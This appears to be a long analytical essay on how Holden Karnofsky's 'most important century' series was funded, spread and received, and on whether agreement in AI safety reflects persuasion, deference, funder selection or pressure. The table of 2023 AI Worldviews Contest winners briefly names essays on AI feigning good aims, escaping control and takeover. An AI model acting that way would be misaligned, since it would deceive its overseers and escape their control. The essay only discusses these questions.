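In February 2022 Karnofsky set out research that could reduce the uncertainty about what to do. His Effective Altruism Forum post, *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, lists eleven questions in three groups. Four are about alignment, including how difficult it will be, which experiments would settle that, and what result would deserve a $1 billion prize. Four are about strategy, such as how an AI company or government should behave as it gets close to transformative AI. The other three are about how the change might unfold, including how longtermist funders should invest in the meantime. Those funders together had tens of billions of dollars, so an extra percentage point of return each year could be worth over $1 billion in a decade.

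Karnofsky estimated that organisations employed fewer than 20 people in total to work full-time on questions like these. He thought the field was so young that a talented person with no background in computing could become one of its 25 most broadly knowledgeable people within a year. He suggested that readers test themselves in stages, first picturing a day spent on one of the questions, then reading enough to begin, and then seeing whether they could manage two hours of focused work in a free day. Those who managed this could try four weeks, aiming for about 60 hours of real progress, and then several months. He expected most people to drop out before the four-week stage.

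He attached no funding to the list. *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* says only that he hoped to explore support or prizes from Open Philanthropy in future. But he invited people to get in touch if they needed help freeing up the four weeks, which a reader could reasonably take as a sign that money might follow. In the comments, someone with a Centre for Effective Altruism address said he was considering grants for people who wanted to try this kind of research.

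The list had a more official status than the series. In their annual review, Karnofsky and Berger count the list, but not the series, among the worldview investigations, so it gives some idea of what the funder, and not just Karnofsky, wanted to know.

Karnofsky was mostly asking for help with what to do if his premises were true. None of the eleven questions is about whether transformative AI will come this century or whether it would cause explosive growth, though some of the answers could reduce the alarm, since alignment might turn out to be easy. Open Philanthropy later ran an essay contest that covered the timing of advanced AI. Karnofsky wanted independent thinkers who could build a worldview of their own but would choose to work on these questions instead, even though they fit within what he calls the conventional wisdom of a well-funded community. Those people would also have been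 his best critics, and the more of them who accepted his invitation, the fewer would have been left to develop a rival view.

The list also shows how much was undecided. Karnofsky thought that a huge amount of talent and money could go into "persuasion alone" if researchers found good arguments that alignment was very hard, or into speeding up AI in particular places if they found good arguments that it was easy. A funder that might pay for either of these nearly opposite campaigns has a strong reason to let outsiders see how it decides.

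### From vigilance to job openings

Karnofsky's advice became more practical in January and February 2023, when he published Cold Takes posts on jobs, AI companies, governments and spreading messages. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, he starts from the idea that people are generally far better at their jobs than at anything else, so a full-time job, or the money from it, is their biggest opportunity to help. He expected his list of the most valuable jobs to change a lot from year to year.

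He sums up the post on AI companies by saying that these companies can do a lot of harm and a lot of good. The shortest of the four, *How major governments can help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023), advises caution, although he thinks governments could be crucial in the long run. On Cold Takes, he described these suggestions as preliminary and said he hoped to add more policy ideas in the coming months. Instead, he stopped prioritizing the blog, and when he returned to it almost a year later, he wrote about jobs again.

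That post, Karnofsky's *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, appeared in January 2024. In it he recalls writing, about two years earlier, that it was hard to point to concrete opportunities. He says that this was changing, and that well-developed organisations now had good jobs for people who knew little about AI risk, or even about AI. In 2021 he could name only a few actions that he was confident would help. In an interview after the post, by which time he was at Anthropic, he told Wiblin that "whatever your skills are, there is probably a way to use them".

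The growth in jobs explains much of this change. It doesn't explain how Karnofsky resolved his uncertainty between the caution and competition frames, and a job at an AI company could look helpful in one and harmful in the other. In 2021, he listed support for well-run labs as an action typical of the competition frame, and his later 80,000 Hours interview on AI risk included a segment on the value of a successful and careful AI lab.

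### A funder's reasons in an advocate's words

There is a good case that a grantmaker of Open Philanthropy's size owes the public an explanation. A foundation has no customers or voters to lose, so it can go on funding a mistaken idea for as long as its money lasts. If it publishes its reasons, outsiders have at least some chance of correcting it. Researchers deciding whether to enter the field can judge whether the work makes sense, and so can people who would have to live with the policies its grantees support. Most readers could not judge this from the technical reports alone, so the funder also owes them a short, readable version.

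Critics within effective altruism accept that Karnofsky had something to explain but object to how he explained it. They think he writes like a fundraiser, making a cause sound as large and urgent as possible to win support. He keeps admitting that his claims sound wild, which can lower a reader's guard. The critics also suspect that idealistic young people want to believe they live at the most exciting moment in history, and that the series gives them this feeling along with the evidence. In their view, someone who wants to find out whether a claim is true should weigh it dispassionately.

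The complaint about the word "wild" is only partly fair. Warning readers that a claim sounds absurd can also remind them that they have good reason to doubt it. Karnofsky himself presents the argument that his thesis has a low prior probability, which few fundraisers would do.

The critics have a stronger case about the title. Karnofsky, who meant it mainly as a wake-up call, has defended it against the milder "extraordinarily important century", arguing that most people start so far from his view that the stronger words leave them with a more accurate impression. That may well be true of those people, but it means he chose the phrase for its effect on a particular audience. A reader already inclined to believe him would come away with an exaggerated idea of what he had shown. A company could not defend an inflated profit forecast by saying that investors are usually too gloomy. By 2023,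 the titles of his advice posts left out even the "could be" in "could be the most important century" and referred simply to helping with "the most important century".

A more sober style would have fixed this, but the series also never estimates how much good any grant on AI would do. GiveWell's write-ups make such estimates for particular donations, which connects the evidence to a decision. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that much of his team's work might still be justified if the chance of living in the most important century were only 0.1 percent, then said he wasn't really sure that it would be. A reader who thinks his 15 to 30 percent is much too high therefore can't work out how low the chance would have to be before Open Philanthropy should have spent the money on something else.

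## Who the series reached and through which channels

Karnofsky hoped the series would win both supporters and critics, which depended partly on who read it. There is good evidence that many people had the chance to read it and that well-known organisations recommended it, but very little about how many changed their minds because of it. People can read an argument, and even recommend it, without accepting it. When the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Karnofsky for his *New York Times* podcast in October 2021, he urged listeners to follow the conversation into "very strange places", but in the same introduction he admitted to having "a lot of trouble believing" some of the predictions (The New York Times, *Transcript*, 2021). Teachers also assign texts they want students to argue with.

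### The forum and 80,000 Hours

Karnofsky published the series on Cold Takes and on the Effective Altruism Forum, where most readers already knew the movement. Lizka's *Intro to AI risk* (2022), a set of introductory readings on the forum, includes two of the twelve posts, Karnofsky's "AI Timelines" and Cotra's guest post. They scored 90 and 157 respectively in members' votes, while a much longer post that Cotra wrote later, about AI takeover, scored 218. The scores don't measure readership, because many readers never vote and some members' votes count for more than others', but they suggest that Cotra's explanation of misalignment won more support on the forum than Karnofsky's defence of his forecast.

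Besides interviewing Karnofsky, 80,000 Hours published *This could be the most important century*, an article that summarises the series and links to all eleven of his own posts, though not to Cotra's. Most of it is about the growth calculation and the claim that every view of the future is wild, and AI comes up only towards the end. There it lists automated research, digital people and transformative AI, and says one can make a good case that "these technologies" have a better than even chance of arriving in our lifetimes. The forecasts behind that figure were about AI, but a reader could easily think that somebody had made a similar estimate for digital people. The article links to MacAskill's reasons for doubting the thesis, and 80,000 Hours admits that it is not yet sure what the thesis implies in practice.

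80,000 Hours was still recommending the series four years later. *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025) presents its choices as the most influential ideas in the current debate, though it adds that 80,000 Hours doesn't agree with everything in them. Another version of the list, *10 essential resources for understanding advanced AI and its risks*, includes the series with a caveat. Both lists also include an essay by Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who argues that advanced AI is probably decades away. The lists show that 80,000 Hours still considered the series influential, but they offer no measurements of its influence.

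### Courses and reading lists

People are more likely to read a text assigned in a course than one they see linked. The clearest example is AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course that the effective altruism group in Cambridge, England, started in 2021. For eight weeks, participants did the readings and met weekly in groups of four to six, with a facilitator, to discuss them for an hour and a half. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, which announced the round for January to March 2022, says that the previous round had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

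For the new round, Karnofsky's post on biological anchors was one of four core readings in the first main week. It took up 30 of that week's 80 minutes of reading, more than any other text. Richard Ngo, who designed the course, kept the post as a core reading in a later version, the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, which he replaced before the 2023 course. That version also lists Cotra's guest post as an optional reading and includes a note that describes PASTA as closely related to artificial general intelligence.

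Ngo asked participants not to spend too much of their discussion on the reading about timelines, since most of the course did not depend on it. He also told them that the biological anchors forecast was fairly consistent with the survey by Grace and colleagues. The forecast fits the survey's best-known answer, but not the much later date that respondents gave to a differently worded question.

Later courses used different posts. The strategy curriculum of MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, opens with "Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1", in which Karnofsky introduces PASTA. The training organisation BlueDot Impact has reposted the Cold Takes recording of Cotra's guest post, *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard With Modern Deep Learning*, for people who prefer to listen to their course readings. But *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's record of a course, lists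 nothing from the series itself. That course assigned three newer Cold Takes posts, on measuring AI safety, deciding when to deploy AI, and what AI companies could do. Its organisers apparently wanted Karnofsky's practical advice more than his case that the century was special.

The EA Handbook, a general introduction to effective altruism, has changed where it lists some of the posts. In July 2022, its optional readings on longtermism, *More to explore on 'What could the future hold?'* (2022), included "All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild". Its optional readings on AI, *More to explore on 'Risks from Artificial Intelligence'* (2022), included "AI Timelines" and Cotra's guest post, along with seven criticisms of worries about AI. An older version of the main AI chapter listed Cotra's post directly after a Vox article, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*.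 By June 2026, the main readings in that chapter, *Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)*, no longer included any post from the series.

The chapter on longtermism, *What could the future hold?*, still had "This Can't Go On" as its only reading under the heading "Hinge of history" as of February 2026. The post is also required reading in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which is the furthest of these courses from effective altruism. Its *Course Syllabus* lists the post beside older writing on rapid change, such as Alvin Toffler's "The Future as a Way of Life" and Vernor Vinge's essay on the technological singularity.

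"This Can't Go On" is an odd choice to represent the series, because it is about economic growth and contains little about AI. Karnofsky later explained in an interview that his central claim was that transformative AI could arrive this century. He included the posts on how strange our time is to answer people who found that claim too suspicious to consider. A student at MIT, or a newcomer working through the handbook, could therefore read the assigned post carefully without encountering the forecast. Counting every course that assigns something from the series would exaggerate how many people have seen its main argument.

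### A film about the series

Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, turned the series into an animated film. Matthew Barnett wrote most of the script, Cotra contributed several paragraphs, and Karnofsky reviewed it and suggested changes. The film seems to date from 2022, since the script describes 2072 as 50 years away. It adds some material to the series, including an illustration of how growth can keep speeding up.

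Imagine a pile of gold that has one piece at midnight, two at noon, four at 6 pm, eight at 9 pm and sixteen at 10:30 pm. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the intervals are

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 hours,

and the pile becomes infinitely large at the next midnight. Someone who looked at it at 10:30 pm and expected it to double once more by midnight would be badly wrong. The script compares this with Roodman's projection for the world economy, but warns viewers not to take the date of 2047 too seriously.

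On the forum, one viewer wrote that without the film they would have read the series months later or not at all. They had expected to find it very unconvincing, and they did. They wanted to know how governments would react, why today's methods should lead to general AI, and whether anyone would act differently if this were only the 17th most important century. This viewer already expected some kind of transformative AI this century and was looking for work in AI safety, so the film can't have convinced them of that, but it did draw their criticism, which was one of Karnofsky's aims. Another viewer lost track of the point about halfway through and had to take a break.

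### Klein and Patel

Klein's podcast probably offered the best chance of reaching people who had never heard of the movement. But the *New York Times* titled the episode "How to Do the Most Good", and its description mentions charitable giving but not AI. The conversation starts with GiveWell, mosquito nets and the history of large foundations. Klein told listeners that the wilder predictions would come at the end, so even an exact audience figure for the episode would not show how many people heard them. Open Philanthropy put a copy of the transcript on its website.

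Klein told listeners that effective altruism had already influenced him for five or six years, and he had given much of his charity money through GiveWell. He still treated Karnofsky's thesis as something to consider without necessarily believing it. He said that entertaining a wider range of predictions can help people see the present more clearly.

Dwarkesh Patel begins the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* by asking Karnofsky to explain the thesis. They recorded the conversation while Karnofsky was still co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. It lasts nearly two hours, with separate parts on bottlenecks, lock-in and Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Patel called Karnofsky one of the most interesting intellectuals alive, but he also tested the argument by asking what would be left of it if someone proved that current AI methods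 could not be scaled up, making transformative AI very unlikely this century.

Karnofsky answered that people should still look for whatever might change the world next. He said that few people trying to do good 300 years ago would have thought about the steam engine, though they probably should have. This conclusion is much less specific than the one in the series and would give a funder little reason to choose AI over other technologies. Patel's listeners therefore heard how much of the case depends on the forecast, but a student who read only "This Can't Go On" would not.

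Interviews like these can also replace the series. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky's guide to his AI writing offers podcast discussions as a shorter alternative to the four-hour recording. Someone might know the argument well without having read any of the posts, and a count of the blog's readers would miss them.

### Which channels Open Philanthropy funded

Open Philanthropy funded some of the organisations that spread the series. The table lists the funding that can be confirmed. "Not established" means there may or may not have been grants.

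| Channel | What it carried | Open Philanthropy's funding |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Forum | The series, and two posts in an introduction to AI risk (2022) | not established |
| 80,000 Hours | An interview (2021), an article and later reading lists | one of its biggest funders in 2021, amount not established |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals and BlueDot Impact | A core reading in 2022, and later an audio version of Cotra's post | not established |
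| EA Handbook | Main and optional readings | not established |
| MATS | First reading of its strategy curriculum | not established |
| MIT course | Required reading | not established |
| Rational Animations | A film (about 2022) | $285,000 in 2021, $1,000,000 in 2023, and $1.5 million or $3.0 million in 2024 |
| Ezra Klein's podcast | An interview (October 2021) | not established |
| Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | An interview | not established |

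The grants to Rational Animations are the best documented. Open Philanthropy first recommended two, totalling $285,000, after inviting applications for projects that would grow the community of people trying to reduce global catastrophic risks. A $1,000,000 grant followed in May 2023, and Open Philanthropy's entry for it dates the earlier support to November 2021, before the film.

Two records of the third grant list different amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Rational Animations video animation costs* lists €2,740,000, or about $2,980,000, over two years. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024) dates the award to February 2024 and lists €1,370,000, exactly half that amount, for the same period. Neither explains the difference, so the channel's total is either about $2.8 million or about $4.3 million.

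All the grants covered animation costs for videos about AI and several other subjects. None of the entries mentions the film about the series, so they don't show that Open Philanthropy commissioned it or paid for it specifically. But they show that Open Philanthropy was supporting the channel before the channel adapted the work of Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, with help from him and a member of his staff.

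### A test on machine-learning researchers

Almost everyone described so far chose to read or recommend the series. In 2022 two researchers tried introductions to AI safety on people who had not sought out such material. They randomly selected people with papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, and about 28 of them read or watched eight short pieces. The participants rated each piece from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

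Cotra's guest post ranked seventh, and a talk by Carlsmith about power-seeking AI ranked last. Both Cotra and Carlsmith were members of Open Philanthropy's staff. Posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, on how AI systems change as they grow ranked first. Cotra's post did somewhat better on information, ranking about level with three others, but it tied with Carlsmith's talk for last place on agreement.

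Participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. Many disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or human extinction. The organisers noted that people in effective altruism tend to like both of the lowest-rated pieces, and concluded that pieces popular in the movement may not work well on machine-learning researchers. If so, the fact that many people in the movement recommend the series is a poor guide to how outsiders would react.

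The study was a small pilot and shows little about the series as a whole. It included only one post from the series, by Cotra, on why AI systems might pursue the wrong aims. Nobody rated Karnofsky's arguments about growth or timing. The same people judged all eight pieces in a set order, so the earlier pieces may have affected how they judged the later ones. One of the two organisers had given a talk that tied for second place.

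The ratings may also reflect the pieces' message as much as their writing. A commenter noticed that some of the better-liked pieces were less insistent about the danger of extinction, while the two least popular were the most direct about it. Gentler introductions might please more researchers but still leave them working on less important problems. The organisers also did not ask what participants had believed beforehand. Someone who agreed strongly with a piece may have already agreed before reading it, while someone who disliked it may have become a little more worried.

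### Looking for changed minds

A later survey shows how one could measure this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, out of 1,090 invited. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four passages, chosen at random. One passage was a WIRED article that did not mention extinction or general AI, so its readers could serve as a baseline. With roughly 28 people per passage, only fairly large effects would stand out, but random assignment makes it possible to separate the effect of reading a text from differences in who chooses to read it.

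None of the four passages came from the series, but the answers people gave before reading them are still relevant to its forecast, because Field defined general AI as systems better than the best human scientists at research in science and engineering, which is close to PASTA. Of those who answered, 42 percent agreed that general AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27 percent thought existing methods could produce it. More than three years after the series ended, its forecast was far from accepted in this group. However, Field doesn't say how many of them had come across the series, and people with strong views on AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

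Open Philanthropy had also tried to find out what brought people into work on the long-term future. In late 2020 it surveyed about 200 people whom its staff and advisers knew and thought likely to do a great deal of good. The survey can't have captured the series' influence, because it closed that November, about seven months before Karnofsky posted his outline. Rose estimates in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the influences the survey recorded happened between 2015 and 2018. The 2020 EA Survey, which had about ten times as many respondents, was also too early to capture the series' influence.

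When Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey asked respondents about 34 organisations, texts and meeting places, the texts got 20 to 30 percent of the credit. That share fell to about 15 percent once personal contacts were included. The written work of some individuals, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, seemed to matter as much as entire organisations. A well-known series could therefore plausibly have a large effect, but conversations and institutions would probably get more of the credit overall.

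Repeating the same survey now would not settle the matter. Respondents reported what had increased their "expected positive impact", and a post could do that by leading someone to a job without changing any of their beliefs. The survey also left out nearly everyone who had looked into this work and turned away, so an argument might look successful even if it repelled ten people for each one it attracted. Open Philanthropy could also see who had given which answers, which is partly why its staff advised mostly ignoring the funder's own ranking.

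These sources give no figures for how many people read or heard the series, or how many changed their minds because of it. They include only a few individual accounts. In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, written in early 2023, a participant in an AI safety course forecasts that human intellectual superiority will largely fade by the end of the century. The participant attributes this forecast mainly to Cotra's report, which Karnofsky was summarising, and then cites Karnofsky's two-thirds estimate. The participant comes close to accepting the argument for the reasons Karnofsky gives, but the account doesn't show what they thought before the course, and it credits Cotra's report more than the series.

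Another participant, from the first round of AGI Safety Fundamentals, did describe changing their mind. They had assumed that any advanced AI would pursue goals, until a course reading by Ngo showed them that this was not logically necessary. This made them less sure of one step in the case for worrying about AI.

Karnofsky's own change of mind took years. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel read him a remark from 2014, in which he said that he could see how to do good in Africa but not for the far future. Karnofsky replied that more than half of the change since then came from thinking about the subject for much longer and getting to know the research, and that most of the rest came from progress in AI. A questionnaire given right after a single reading would probably miss a change like that.

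## Persuasion, deference, selection and pressure

A field can come to share its funder's view with much less thought than Karnofsky gave it. People can take the view on trust, the funder can pay mostly people who already held it, or doubters can keep quiet. In each case, an outsider would see a growing number of researchers who say that AI may transform the world this century.

| Route to agreement | What happens | What would point to it |
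|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | People assess the reasons for themselves and change their minds | They can say which step convinced them, and the argument works as well without its author's name on it |
| Deference | People adopt a belief because of who holds it | Their forecasts move when a respected person's forecast moves, before they know why it moved |
| Selection | Funding, hiring or attraction changes who is in the field | Individuals keep their old views, but the people who leave or fail to get in think differently from those who stay |
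| Pressure | People say or work on what they expect to bring in money | Anonymous answers differ from signed ones, or opinions change when a grant ends |

Only persuasion adds much evidence for the argument, because each person who assesses it might have found a mistake. Someone who defers adds nothing to the judgment of the person they defer to. Selection changes the number of supporters without anyone rethinking the argument, and pressure hides objections that others would want to hear. The routes often mix, as when a student takes a forecast on trust and checks it a year later. A one-time survey of people's beliefs can't separate these routes.

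### A hundred groups

Suppose that 30 of 100 research groups agree with a funder, which pays for 60 percent of the groups that agree and 20 percent of the rest. It funds 18 of the 30 and 14 of the other 70, or 32 in total. The share of funded groups that agree is therefore

18 ÷ 32 ≈ 56 percent,

though nobody has changed their mind. A visitor who met only the grantees would find a majority for a view that most of the field rejects. Among the 68 groups without funding, only 12 agree, or about 18 percent.

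The effect can build up over repeated rounds of funding. If the unfunded groups close and new groups with the same mix of views as the survivors take their place, a second round on the same terms raises agreement among grantees to 79 percent, and a third raises it to 92 percent.

Someone who knew the two funding rates could correct for the distortion. The funder is three times as likely to fund a group that agrees, so the odds of agreement among its grantees are three times the odds in the field. Dividing the grantees' odds by three gives back the original 30 percent. But working out the rates requires knowing the views of rejected applicants, and a public list of grants leaves those applicants out.

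A funder can select in this way without testing anyone's beliefs. In 2021, Karnofsky thought that people who didn't share his view of the world would struggle to become grantees he was excited about. Familiarity can have a similar effect. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in the online AI publication Transformer, the independent researcher Alex Altair explains that taking on someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Choosing acquaintances is a sensible way to save time, but people who know one another have often read the same things.

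Selection can also happen among people who agree that AI is dangerous. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, she has publicly accused Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) of not funding her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation doesn't establish the funder's motive. But if a funder consistently turns down groups that favour one remedy, the groups that survive will seem to agree on other remedies.

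The funder's view could still be right. A charity that wants to cure a disease will prefer scientists who think a cure is possible, and they may well be the better scientists. Its grantees will therefore probably agree that a cure is possible, whether or not it is.

### Ten people and one essay

Deference causes a different mistake in counting. Suppose ten people accept a claim, and the fact that any one of them accepts it would be evidence at 3 to 1. If they reached their views independently, the combined evidence is

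3^10 = 59,049 to 1.

If all ten people rely on one essay, their agreement is still only worth 3 to 1 as evidence. Someone who started at 10 percent should then go up to only 25 percent, compared with above 99.9 percent if all ten had reached the belief independently. If seven rely on the essay and three worked the matter out alone, there are four separate pieces of evidence, together worth 81 to 1, and the probability rises to 90 percent. A listener therefore needs to know where each person got the belief.

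*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related site, ranked the three people they deferred to most about when advanced AI would arrive. The most common answers were Cotra and the respondent's own judgment, each at least twice as common as any of the rest. Karnofsky was in the next group, along with Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo.

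Clarke also combined people whose views rest on similar assumptions. One group, which Clarke called the Open Philanthropy cluster, contains Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors method. Clarke was right to do this, because a respondent who named Cotra first and Karnofsky second was relying on much the same forecast twice. The problem began with the series, because Karnofsky's staff produced three of the four forecasts he used.

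The survey may well understate how much people defer. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often defer in turn to the popular ones, and was surprised by how many respondents claimed a view of their own. People may like to think of themselves as independent, and one commenter suggested that the results show whom people claim to defer to. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much they must check a borrowed opinion before it counts as their own. Anyone could take part, so the 91 respondents may not be typical even of the two forums' users.

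A companion post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suggests more honest ways to state a forecast. Someone might say that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and haven't yet decided whether they accept all its assumptions. The post also defends some deference, because a field needs people to do serious work under different assumptions about timing, and they can't all investigate timing first. It is reasonable to defer when choosing what to work on, but a mistake to count the resulting work as further evidence for the date.

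### A discussion at the Future of Humanity Institute

One critic of the series first read some of the posts as drafts when he joined a programme for new researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The newcomers were allowed to read them for a discussion at one of their introductory meetings. He was astonished that clever people with conventional academic backgrounds seemed to accept such an unusual worldview based on fairly informal arguments.

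He saw the same thing many times afterwards. He thought Karnofsky's expertise and track record could not fully explain how much people deferred to him, and came to see their behavior more as a weakness for "big, exciting, and unlikely claims" than as deference. He thought the unlikeliness was part of the attraction, because it made people feel they belonged to a club that had noticed something other clever people had missed.

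The critic's account is valuable because he was in the room, but the newcomers' agreement has several possible explanations. They had read the drafts, which may have persuaded some of them. They had also chosen to join an institute known for its work on threats to human survival, so many of them probably held similar views when they arrived. Open Philanthropy had helped to fund the institute, so some of them may have felt pressure to agree, though people at an introductory discussion may not have been thinking about funding. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have had to ask the newcomers for their estimates before they read anything, and then give half of them the drafts without Karnofsky's name.

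He was also recalling the meeting about two years later, in an essay arguing that the movement's intellectual standards were too low. His memory may be right, but somebody who had liked the posts might remember a lively argument.

His acknowledgements are better evidence about pressure. He thanks Open Philanthropy, among others, for supporting him at various points while he prepared the essay, yet the essay accuses Open Philanthropy's co-founder of putting persuasion above the search for truth. So at least one person with the organisation's support was willing to criticise one of its leaders harshly and in public, despite the prospect of losing money.

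One case can't show how many other grantees kept quiet. If ten had wanted to write such an essay and nine had decided against it, readers would still see only one. The case also doesn't show whether the essay affected his chances of later funding, or whether he would have felt as free to attack a particular grant.

The critic himself gives a more ordinary reason for silence. People may stay silent because it takes a lot of effort to criticize vague work well. Someone has to clarify the argument before anyone can say exactly what is wrong with it, and people who find it unconvincing have little reason to bother. The argument can then gain credibility because nobody has published an objection. One reader replied that the series had received surprisingly little scrutiny for a text that was becoming standard introductory reading.

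### Why every sceptic seems to be wrong

The critic also borrows an argument from the economist Philip Trammell about how people respond to unusual claims, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money in the world or that Sikhism is true. Some people find the first arguments weak and lose interest. The others raise objections, hear further arguments in reply, and again either leave or continue. How convincing an argument seems depends partly on how good it is and partly on chance, so those who stay tend to be the people whom chance inclined towards the claim.

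After a few rounds of selection, most people who know the full case believe it, but most people in a random group might reject it after hearing all of it. Believers can easily take the agreement among those who know the case as a sign that it convinces anyone who studies it properly.

The effect is stronger if the argument is a long chain. Suppose 1,000 people start on an argument with ten steps, and each step convinces 90 percent of those who reach it. A hundred people leave at the first step, 90 at the second and 81 at the third. The share who accept all ten is

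0.9^10 ≈ 35 percent,

or 349 people. The other 651 have rejected the argument, but at ten different places. A believer who talks to any one of them hears an objection to a single step, which nine out of ten of the people who considered that step thought was sound. The believer can therefore find every sceptic unconvincing while most people who looked at the argument turned it down.

Karnofsky's case has several steps, and different critics question different ones. Jones has doubts about explosive growth, while Cowen doubts that anyone can tell which century is decisive. Others may accept both steps and reject lock-in. Someone who accepts the whole argument can treat each critic as an isolated dissenter, and may have a fair answer to each, without noticing how many people doubt at least one step.

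Readers who lose interest in an argument can provide more evidence about it than those who stay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that careful readers accept a sound argument 90 percent of the time and a flawed one 60 percent of the time. Each acceptance then provides a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favor of the argument being sound, and ten provide about 58 if the readers judge independently. Each rejection provides a factor of 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25, so three rejections bring the total down to 0.9, which is slight evidence against the argument. If those three readers lost interest and wrote nothing, an observer would see only the ten supporters.

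But a correct theory that is hard to follow would lose people in the same way, some of them through their own mistakes. Trammell's argument gives believers a reason to be less confident, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A better test would be to ask randomly chosen people to consider Karnofsky's full case. The pilot study and Field's survey of machine-learning researchers partly did this, but neither presented the whole case.

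### Paying for disagreement

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy offered prize money for essays that could change its mind about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays on either the probability that people would develop AGI by 1 January 2043 or the probability that, if they developed it by 2070, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. The contest succeeded a larger one run by the Future Fund, the grantmaker of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had collapsed in 2022.

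A panel of Open Philanthropy employees judged the essays. Two thirds of the score was for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest was for clarifying concepts. The judges stayed anonymous so that entrants would not write for one person's tastes, but Open Philanthropy published the range of their probability estimates, which was about 10 to 45 percent for general AI by 2043 and about 5 to 50 percent for catastrophe.

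The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the choice of judges. He wrote in the comments that groups of like-minded people who choose one another are especially prone to groupthink, and that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally put only one or two of its own people on the panel. Schukraft, who ran the contest, shared the worry about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people with Open Philanthropy's basic worldview, and feared that the judges might miss a good point written in an unfamiliar style. He and his colleagues had considered outside judges but decided against them, because the aim was to change Open Philanthropy's thinking and an outsider would find it harder to represent that thinking.

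Both positions make sense because they concern different aims. Only the staff can say which arguments changed their minds. But a group with a shared blind spot is badly placed to reward an essay that points it out. Outside judges could have awarded a separate prize, and differences between the two lists of winners would have been informative.

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries for its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. Six winners shared $225,000 (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

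| Prize | Winner | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect advanced AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly become far more capable and escape control |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI is less than 1 percent likely, by default, to feign good aims while pursuing others |
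| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable cases can provide starting probabilities for an AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably not an existential danger |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Taking proper account of uncertainty makes the risk look lower |

Open Philanthropy had therefore funded real disagreement. Good Ventures lists the prizes among its awards on the risks of advanced AI, so a count of the people it has funded in this area would include some who think the risks are overstated.

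Open Philanthropy also awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had not funded the tournament. Two months after the tournament ended, Open Philanthropy recommended its $6.3 million for the institute, so the next challenge from the same people would come from a grantee.

The contest seems to have had little effect on the judges. When a reader asked how it had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft answered that he would not describe the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He added that the organisation had no single view, and that the winners of a contest seeking challenges would naturally be more sceptical than the staff. Open Philanthropy had published a range of probabilities before the contest, but the announcement gives none from after it.

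There are at least three explanations for this. The staff may already have known the best objections, the objections may have been weak, or the judges may have been hard to persuade. Another reader asked which essays had changed a judge's estimate or clarified a disagreement. A list would have helped readers distinguish between these explanations and helped critics choose which arguments to develop. The announcement says only that the judges found some of the winners' arguments much more compelling than others, without saying which.

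Most of the winners also didn't challenge Karnofsky's timing forecast. One disappointed entrant counted five of the six as essays on risk. The exception was the essay on markets, which argues that investors who expected transformative AI soon would already have pushed interest rates up, so either the markets are wrong or such AI isn't coming soon. Several commenters thought this was easy to answer because, they said, most investors had never considered the possibility. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already written a rebuttal and regretted not entering it. Another commenter defended the essay for working out what a market that expected such AI would look like, instead of asserting that investors had ignored it.

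Someone else worried that readers would defer to Open Philanthropy's choice of critics and put the winning essays on reading lists, even though the judges did not endorse everything in them. Schukraft had tried to prevent this by warning that another panel could reasonably have picked different winners. But even with such a warning, a prize from the field's largest funder draws attention to some objections and away from others.

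The contest probably did more to ease pressure than to counter selection. It showed applicants that Open Philanthropy would pay for essays it disagreed with, which should have made some of them less afraid of criticising it. But a single $50,000 prize can't fund a rival research group for long. The prizes and the tournament award totalled $300,000, less than a third of what Open Philanthropy recommended that year for the YouTube channel that had adapted Karnofsky's series.

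### A small field with one large funder

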